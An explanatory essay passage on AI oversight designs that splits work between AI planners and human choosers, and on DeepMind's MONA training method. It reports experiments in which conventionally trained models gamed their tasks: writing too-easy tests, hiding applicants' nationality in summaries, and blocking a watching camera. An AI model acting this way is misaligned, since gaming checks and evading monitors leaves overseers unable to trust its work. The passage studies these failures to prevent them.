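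Human choosers can help only if they understand the plans. If they see just the five highest-scoring plans out of 10,000, any harmful plans that the critics missed will be at the top of the list. Veedrac raises a related worry about systems that only give advice. People might follow good advice on making paperclips, build self-replicating machines, and then find that anyone could misuse them.

Dividing the work also takes time and human attention. In the discussion of Shah's essay, the researcher Wei Dai says that goal-directed agents are economically efficient by default, while the alternatives have to be made both efficient and safe. Competition may push developers back towards goal-directed agents. Shah replies that a system is less efficient if it might cause a catastrophe, and hopes that developers can be persuaded of this.

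Some evidence supports Dai's worry. Oota and colleagues' search executor, which tries several plans, did best on household tasks with two of the three models. Its search was very small, but the result shows why a developer might want a larger one. Drexler's 2023 proposal is a conceptual sketch, so it doesn't show how much performance an open agency would lose.

### Approving one step at a time

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a training method called MONA, short for *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive later. If blocking a camera at step one lets an agent cheat at step five, training reinforces blocking the camera. MONA removes this connection:

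```
ordinary training: credit = reward now + rewards at later steps
MONA:              credit = reward now + overseer's approval now
```

The overseer approves actions that seem likely to have good consequences. Later outcomes don't change the credit an action receives, so a strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't see earns no extra credit.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

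- *Writing code*: a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy.
- *Reviewing loans*: a language model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan. The reward was biased by nationality, and with ordinary training the model learned to hide that information in its summary.
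- *Moving boxes*: an agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more.

MONA prevented these strategies without the researchers having to detect them first. In the coding task, the model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

This is good evidence that the method can work, but the tasks were small, and the two with language models had only two steps each. Models trained with MONA also miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. The robot won't learn an odd first move that would save it an hour unless the overseer can see why the move might help. This loss is probably greatest on long and difficult tasks, where developers most want models that find solutions people would miss.

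MONA doesn't protect against harm within a single step. Veedrac's model wrote its whole program in one answer, so safety would depend on whether the overseer approved of that answer. MONA also doesn't limit what a designer does with the model after training. If she has it write 10,000 plans and picks the one with the highest predicted success, her selection favours plans that work for reasons no overseer has approved. She would still have to limit how many plans she compares, or have someone check the winner before the robot commits to it.
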